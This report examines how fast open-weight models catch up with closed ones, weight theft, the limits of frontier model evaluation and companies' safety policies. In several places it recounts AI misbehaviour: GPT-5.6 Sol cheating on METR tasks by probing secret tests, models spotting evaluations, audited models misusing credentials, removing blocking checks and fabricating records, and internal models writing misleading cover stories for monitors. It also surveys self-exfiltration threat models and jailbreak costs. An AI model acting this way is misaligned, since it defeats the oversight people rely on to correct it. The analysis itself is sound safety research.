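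This route starts from the best open-weight model available, so it depends on what others choose to publish. It also requires enough hardware, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that researchers at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 had recorded no attack that used Kimi K3, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. The hackers preferred DeepSeek's weaker but cheaper models. A company that wants to compete with leading developers can presumably afford more than a group of hackers can.

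A publisher can also try to leave a dangerous skill out of a model from the start. Moonshot removed dangerous cyber material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights in November 2026. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that this lowered the model's cyber performance by 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, where its predecessor had scored 33. Moonshot says that better coding data in general had also made the model better at hacking. If so, a publisher cannot easily filter out a dangerous skill that develops from a useful one.

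### Theft of weights

A developer can steal the strongest model in existence, even if its owner has not released it. The thief needs a way into the owner's network or help from an insider, time to copy the files, and hardware to run them. Copying a terabyte at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If the owner caps outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, it takes about nine days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing.

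The stolen model also comes without the owner's monitoring and filters. However, the thief receives no later improvements and may lack the knowledge to develop the model further.

Outsiders have little evidence about model theft, since neither thieves nor victims have much reason to announce it. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described ransomware aimed at trained AI models on corporate networks, according to Fortune (2026). Models make good targets because they are expensive to train and their owners may have no backup copies. Such attackers want a ransom, however, and may have no interest in running the model. The case shows that criminals know models are valuable, but it is not evidence that anyone has stolen a leading developer's best model.

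### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models show most clearly how quickly capability spreads, because anyone can test them. Researchers usually take the best open model and ask how long ago the best closed models (those available only through a service the developer controls) were at the same level.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test favors open models. Epoch re-estimated all the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these samples. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months.

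Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is an example of the stricter comparison. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. The average gap between the best open and closed models was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. OpenAI took eight and a half months to improve by about that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The familiar estimate of a four-month lag is therefore at the low end of what the same data could support.

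In a study published in July 2026, AISI tested only cyber skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring more than ten years of experience. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months before it.

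AISI's longer tests use simulated computer networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is a little less than seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than another Anthropic model seven months older than itself. AISI's overall estimate of the lag, 4 to 7 months, combines the two kinds of test. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

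AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI also cannot tell whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

In an experiment that Wired reported in November 2026, Vals, a company that evaluates AI, compared models' hacking ability in two simulated corporate settings. In the easier one, a model had to break into a company's network through its public website. In the harder one, it had to break into one company to reach another. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model, achieved about 81 percent of the objectives overall and a DeepSeek model 73 percent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează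 cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of the experiment. In the harder setting, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21. A Russian account, The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, describes the overall figures as averages of the two tests. If they are plain averages, DeepSeek's model did slightly better in the easier setting, with about 78 percent against 75.

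Two settings are a small sample, but the pattern matches AISI's. The open model kept up on shorter tasks but fell behind on a long chain of steps, the kind of task that is probably closer to what a system would have to manage to cause a disaster by itself.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI saw it narrow on cyber tasks, but it grew slightly on Epoch's general index, where it had averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Estimates for a single model also differ. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, while Epoch AI put it 6 to 7 months behind on its cyber index. Another study, which 4o4 AI describes from a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, measured hacking ability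 by how long tasks take human experts and put the open-weight GLM-5 model 5.7 months behind. Most of these estimates fall between about three and seven months.

### What the lag gives people time to do

During the lag, an ability exists only in models whose developers can still monitor users, add safeguards or withdraw access. AISI calls this lag a preparation time. Network defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar models appear without the same safeguards.

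Some evidence suggests this time is useful. In April 2026, Anthropic gave 13 large American companies an early version of Claude Mythos, a model very good at finding software flaws. A paper cited by Mediafax compared them with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not get access. The 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. But Anthropic chose the companies, and when the paper compared them with 26 large companies from outside China, the gain shrank to about 40 percent.

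After defenders write a repair for a software flaw, they still have to deliver it to users, and a repair that becomes public before then can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study repairs to the Firefox browser that had been public for a time before users received the update. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

The lag also gives time to learn how models at a new level of ability malfunction. Suppose leading developers need three months to discover that such models tend to break out of test environments, and other organisations need two more months to install a defence. The defence would be ready two months before less careful developers reach that level if they are seven months behind, but a month after if they are four months behind. Nobody has measured how long this work would take for an ASI. The example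 also assumes that the leading developers look for the problem and tell others what they find.

Some people think a short lag is less serious. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, because the leak would have accelerated existing risks without changing their nature. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" may not have been the right word. His argument concerns what hackers do with present models and harm that people can repair as they go, so it is less reassuring about a system that could act against its developer's wishes and resist repair.

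In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that nobody can now confine these skills to well-meaning users.

### Why the measured lag may mislead

Open-weight models may look better in tests than they are. Epoch notes evidence that they do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public ones. A model may also remember answers from its training data. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the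 successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory inflates the scores of both kinds of model and may not much change how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Tuning does not fully explain how well open-weight models perform. An Israeli company called A Security tested models on new web applications with hidden flaws, which no model could have seen in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent, and that both matched or beat five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The test included no closed models from Anthropic, and it measured how well each model worked inside the company's own product. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* describes how a company called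 Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in live networks.

A developer that matches last winter's best model may still have too few chips to run its own model at the same scale, or to do the experiments needed to stay only a few months behind. US export controls on advanced chips worsen this shortage for Chinese developers. Low running costs partly offset it. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. About 70 attempts with the weaker model therefore cost as much as one with the stronger, which helps if one success is enough and the weaker model can sometimes succeed.

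A lag in months also doesn't measure how far apart the models are in ability today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long an open model took to catch up at 51, but it doesn't predict how long one will take to reach 60. CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

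The best closed models have since improved. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated corporate network in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios in Irregular's tests, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12. The two models' scenarios were not identical.

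Even these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and Epoch points out that leading companies do not always release their most capable ones, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a company holds a model for three months before anyone outside can test it, a measured lag of four months is actually seven. The extra months improve safety only if the company uses them to test the model or lets defenders use it. If the company uses them to build its next model, the rest of the world gets no extra time to prepare.

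Past lags are a poor guide to how soon other developers will match the next important advance. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4. When OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek had a capable open version within four months. The lag probably depends on whether an advance needs enormous computing power or mainly a good idea, because ideas spread much faster once people know they work. Developers with little concern for safety could therefore reach ASI quite soon after the first developer if the step needs mainly an idea, but they may be years behind if it needs far more chips than they can buy, unless they steal the result.

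## What adequate evaluation requires and why people may be unable to provide it

A developer has to find out what a powerful model can do and how it will behave, however the developer obtained it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed the sequence of steps that evaluators still largely follow. The paper used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

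### From a feared harm to a decision

An evaluation starts with a specific harm. Suppose a developer fears that its model will copy itself to outside computers and keep running where nobody can switch it off. Evaluators first work out which skills the model would need. Those listed by Shevlane and colleagues include breaking out of its local environment, exploiting gaps in monitoring, earning money and using it to buy computing power. This step limits all the later ones, because nobody can test for a harm they have not thought of, and a highly capable model may find routes to harm that no human has considered.

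The evaluators then test for capability by setting tasks that require these skills and trying to get the best possible performance out of the model, with better prompts, extra tools or further training. They also need a version that does not refuse, or they could mistake a refusal for inability. Success clearly shows that the model has the skill, but failure may only mean that the evaluators have not found the right way to ask. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform much better.

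Evaluators must then test whether the model tends to use the skill, which Shevlane and colleagues call a question of alignment. They can set up a "honeypot", a situation in which the model could easily do the forbidden thing, and see whether it does. For the self-copying model, they might leave a password to an outside server where the model will find it. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment to be the hardest part to test, because a model has to behave well across a huge variety of settings. A model may say that it does not object to being shut down and still resist when it has a real chance to. They therefore wanted researchers to study the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

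If the model has a dangerous skill and might use it, the developer has to know whether its safeguards would work. Testers attack the monitoring, the isolation and the limits on access, treating the model as a possible attacker alongside thieves and dishonest staff. Outsiders then repeat the work because the developer has an interest in the result. They cannot replace the developer's own staff, who know the model best and have the deepest access to it.

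Finally, a developer has to make a series of decisions based on its evaluations. It can test smaller models for warning signs before a large training run, and test the new model at intervals during the run. If the results are bad enough, it should delay or pause the run, change its methods or train a weaker model. If they are good, it should release the model gradually and keep testing, since users will find uses that nobody expected. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its skills would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued the wrong goals.

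Under this rule, evaluators need much less evidence of good behaviour from a model that lacks the necessary skills. The research nonprofit METR reasoned this way when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It concentrated on capability because it considered this the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models (METR, 2026). An ASI would, by definition, have most of these skills, so the case for its safety would have to rest on tests of its tendencies and its safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues considered tests of tendencies the hardest.

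### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, much of this was a plan for problems that models had only mildly or not at all. Shevlane and colleagues listed the ability to distinguish testing from deployment as a dangerous capability, and researchers now measure it in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Shevlane and colleagues also warned that a badly managed test could cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face during safety testing.

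The original plan barely covered models that a developer uses only in-house, though it did mention that these might need evaluation too. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, now argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a smart model with the wrong goals would already cause harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, even thorough testing just before release starts too late. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quoted him in July 2026 among evaluators who want outside testing to begin during training.

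### What a clean record can prove

Even an honest test of a cooperative model proves less than people tend to assume. Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that evaluators run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

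(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.001, which allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials would raise the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

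Whether this is good enough depends on how serious the failure is. A thousand deleted files in a million uses is a nuisance, but even a single escape of a dangerous system might be unacceptable. Evaluators can run millions of trials if each one is a short question. If each trial takes an agent a day, 3,000 trials take more than eight years of running time, though many copies can work in parallel.

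The trials also have to be independent. Evaluators who run 30 scenarios 100 times each have 3,000 results, but if a model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, they learn little more than they would from 30 trials, and the bound is about 10 percent.

Another condition is that the tests resemble real use, and a model that recognises tests may violate it badly. Imagine a model that misbehaves only when it believes its actions are real, and that mistakes a fraction m of the tests for real use. Only those tests can reveal anything, so the bound becomes

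p ≈ 3/(m × n)

If m is one fifth, only 600 of the 3,000 trials are informative, and the bound rises to 5,000 failures in a million uses. If m is zero, the clean record provides no evidence about real use, no matter how many trials the evaluators add.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. Good evaluators look for situations where the model is most likely to fail rather than choosing situations at random, so a clean record on their tests is more reassuring than one from the same number of ordinary conversations. This works only if the evaluators can guess where the model will fail, which is harder when the system understands the situation better than they do.

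A developer can also weaken a good test by using it too often. Suppose a test detects a certain fault 90 percent of the time, and the developer keeps retraining and retesting without fixing the fault. Over ten independent attempts, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one faulty version passes. Shevlane and colleagues compare deliberate training to pass an audit to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only during tests. They point out that even honest developers may gradually come to train models to pass if they keep only the training methods whose models do so.

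### Three time horizons for one model

Capability tests should be easier than tests of what a model tends to do, because evaluators only have to see whether the model can do something. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled human two hours.

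To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. When a model solves nearly all of the tasks, evaluators can no longer use them to estimate the upper limit of its ability, and they call the benchmark saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, and the confidence interval for its time horizon was 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. David Rein of METR wrote that "we really mean it" when METR calls a measurement extremely noisy.

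METR had another problem evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

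The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the resulting interval extends from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

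METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and the figures measure somewhat different things. Counting cheating as failure shows what the model achieves within the rules, which is what most customers want to know. A model that breaks into the hidden answers has demonstrated a skill that is relevant to someone worried about a system that ignores its rules, although this doesn't mean it could do 270 hours of honest engineering.

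METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and had not crossed the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge a model that improves on its predecessors at the usual pace. It would work badly for a model that made a sudden leap, which is when an independent measurement would matter most.

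Evaluators can respond to saturation by writing harder tests, so it is partly a matter of money and effort. In November 2026, METR added tasks that take humans far longer and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). But people must also do each new set of tasks for comparison, which is slow when a single task takes weeks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's account of the new results, still describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

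### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a problem even when a model does not cheat. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use by asking them about 746 records of model interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUROC scores, which give the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family did best.

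The scores measure whether models can recognize a test when asked, but not how often they consider the possibility unprompted or whether they then behave differently. The measurement is also sensitive to which models are used. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, and which model had produced the real interactions accounted for 11 percent of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

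A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen comes closer to actual behaviour. OpenAI drew on it in a post about how it measures alignment, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The study compared six models' written reasoning in a safety test called "Respecting Warnings" with their reasoning in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84 percent of test cases, but in only 5 to 24 percent of real ones.

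Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, contrary to the usual fear that models behave better when they think someone is watching. The reason seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

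So evaluation awareness does not always make a model look safer than it is, but a developer still cannot infer the real failure rate from the test, or know in advance whether the test overstates or understates it. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently, so suppressing all such thoughts is not a reliable goal. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

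More realistic tests help for a while, but later models may recognise them as tests. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at noticing artificial data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain reaction. Models can detect even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools make mistakes. OpenAI fears that more capable models could use this ability to fake good behaviour during training or to get around oversight inside the company.

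Researchers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so Li and colleagues treat these written signs as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. Researchers have also changed models' safety-related behaviour by strengthening or removing internal signals connected with awareness of being tested. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

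GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents of this kind, so METR thinks OpenAI would probably also have noticed something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sensible, but it means that no simple test result would show a very capable model to be safe. METR says that a traditional evaluation before deployment cannot settle the matter, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

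### Work that people cannot judge

Evaluators also need to know whether the model has done a task well, which doesn't always require being able to do the task themselves. A mathematician can check a proof that she could never have found, and a program can check a proof written in a formal language. A chess player can tell that a much stronger engine has won. People might therefore be able to verify some of the work of even a superintelligent system.

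Safety questions are often harder to check. Shevlane and colleagues mention a coding assistant that inserts subtle bugs for later use. A reviewer would have to find a deliberate flaw in perhaps hundreds of thousands of lines of code, written by a system that can predict better than the reviewer what reviewers overlook. A plan to reorganise a power grid might look excellent to every engineer who reads it, then fail years later under conditions that only the system predicted.

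AI systems can help people evaluate models. OpenAI, for example, gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search for faults in its models. According to Infobae, these audits found models that had used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. People can examine and confirm each of these findings. A report that the auditor found nothing is much harder to confirm, because people would have to repeat a search they couldn't do without the auditor.

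This makes AI-assisted evaluation circular for the most capable models. If people cannot judge whether system A is safe, they can ask system B, but then they need grounds to trust B's judgement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling justification for trusting those systems. The paper describes how a system with the wrong goals could falsify safety experiments or fail to report harmful behaviour in another system it was supposed to evaluate.

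Using several auditors helps if they make different mistakes. If three auditors each miss 10 percent of faults, and their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1 percent. But if similar training leaves them all unable to detect the same 5 percent of faults, together they miss at least that 5 percent, and a fourth auditor with the same training would miss those faults too.

People can make the use of AI to audit AI less circular. They can hide known faults in a model and see whether the auditor finds them, although this works only for faults that people can create. They can also use an older, weaker auditor that they have better reasons to trust, but it may not understand the stronger model's work. AI systems cannot yet take over test design either. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff reportedly did not consider any of them useful, and models were also worse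 than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. These are only two tasks, and models may well improve at both, but someone would still need to establish that better auditors are honest.

### Testers who cannot keep up

Outside evaluators also have limited time and access. Some told Axios in July 2026 that companies gave them far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model with a usage cap, so they reach the cap before they can run a large test.

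Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a customer wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, his company would need to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. If a model failed 20 independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate would still be about 14 percent.

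Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says testers get short deadlines and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". METR's reports give some support to this concern. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. It advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

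Deeper access doesn't remove the problem. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could have helped other developers move faster. That may be true, and the redaction may even be good for safety, because rapid copying shrinks a developer's lead. But outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

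Publishing results also carries risks. Shevlane and colleagues feared that a developer that learned from a rival's test results that it was behind might cut safety to catch up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know each other's capabilities do the same. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers warn each other promptly about alignment problems but share capability results more sparingly.

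### Doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

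The sources are unnamed, and readers cannot tell how many were current employees or what share of the staff agreed with them. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a journalist than others do. But the claims are bad for companies in which employees often hold shares, which makes marketing a less likely motive. If the report of misleading reasoning is accurate, it weakens one of the better tools evaluators have. In June, METR had praised OpenAI for not training its model against the written reasoning, since such training would teach the model to conceal its intentions. Mills also says that none of the internal models is an ASI yet.

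An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson directly denied that employees have these doubts.

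Some people propose keeping the strongest models inside the companies that develop them and selling only products built with them. This would keep outsiders from misusing the models directly, but it would do much less to protect against malfunction. A model that writes code and runs experiments for its developer already has a lot of access, and fewer outsiders could study it.

### Skipped tests and missing tests

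A developer can therefore deploy without adequate evaluation in two different ways. One developer removes the refusals from a downloaded model, connects it to the internet and sells it the same week, although it could have bought or borrowed suitable tests. Another spends months on every test its staff can devise, invites outsiders to test the model, learns that the model's ability lies somewhere between 13 and 11,400 hours, and deploys anyway. The second developer looks far more responsible and has learned a good deal, but if the model is dangerous enough, it also lacks sound grounds for deploying.

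A duty to test would change what the first developer does, but the second would comply with it and still deploy. The second developer also needs a rule about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Under one such rule, which Shevlane and colleagues call "careful scaling", a developer that is not confident it can make the planned model safe trains a smaller or weaker one instead.

Such a rule need not require proof of safety, which no test can provide. People accept aircraft and medicines without it, and a model that clearly cannot do serious damage needs far less evidence than an ASI would. The strongest objection to the rule, that a developer waiting for proof would never deploy, is harder to answer for models whose skills evaluators can no longer put an upper limit on. A developer might hold such a model back for years, and the race models imply that it would be tempted to treat inconclusive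 results as good enough.

Tests can reveal danger even if they cannot establish safety, so their limits do not excuse a developer from running them. If a model tries to escape in 1 percent of realistic situations, 300 independent trials have about a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once, provided that it does not recognise them as tests. A developer that skips those trials will probably learn about the fault only after deployment.

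## Which developers apply safety controls and how competition weakens them

A developer without a plan for alarming test results will have to make one after it has built the model, under pressure from a close rival. Many companies have therefore published plans in advance, which METR calls frontier safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies had published theirs by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

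### What companies promise in writing

METR looked for nine elements in these policies. The central one is a capability threshold, a level of skill at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The others are security for the model's weights, safeguards on the model once deployed, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, a commitment to bring out the model's full abilities in tests, a timetable for testing, oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

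All twelve policies cover safeguards, oversight and updates, and eleven cover the security of the weights. More demanding commitments are less common. Nine companies say when they would halt deployment, eight say when they would halt development, and seven commit to tests that bring out the model's full abilities. Only six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon's lacks only the conditions for halting development. The policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lacks those conditions, the commitment to bring out full abilities, and the timetable.

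None of the twelve companies is Chinese or based in the European Union, so DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and France's Mistral are missing. A company can test its models carefully without publishing a policy, but then outsiders have no promise to hold it to.

METR's count shows whether a policy covers a subject, but it is a poor measure of how strict the policy is. For example, it counts both OpenAI and xAI as having thresholds. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches "High", and even during development for one that reaches "Critical". xAI's policy sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

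Most of the policies also cover misuse more than malfunction. Meta's and G42's cover only cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Naver of South Korea and xAI are the only companies that list misalignment or loss of control among the dangers. Several others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, but this is only part of the malfunction problem.

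Weight security is the hardest of these promises for outsiders to check, because a company that described its defences in detail would help thieves. Theft is hardly an issue for a developer that publishes its weights.

### How outsiders score the developers

Twice a year, an independent panel of experts grades nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American think tank, organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI, so it is not neutral. It hopes public grades will pressure companies that have competitive reasons to neglect safety. The panel uses public data and information from the companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The panel grades the companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability,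 and information sharing.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first with a C+ and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. OpenAI ranked first on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral last. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud placed fifth and sixth, ahead of the American company xAI and the only European company, Mistral, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to its safety practices.

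Such a grade combines technical work, governance and openness. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grade does not certify how safely a particular model performs.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak, a method of getting a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks despite its safeguards. It tested four models under identical conditions. For Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no broadly effective jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000. Jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300, and as little as $24 in Grok's weakest area.

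| Developer | Elements in its policy, out of nine (METR, December 2025) | Grade or rank (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) | Cost of a reliable jailbreak (FAR.AI, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | C+ (2.66) | None found below about $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 9 | C (2.28) | None found below about $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | C (2.01) | Under $300 |
| Meta | 9 | Fourth | Not tested |
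| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | No policy | Fifth and sixth | Not tested |
| xAI | 6 | F (0.65) | Under $300 |
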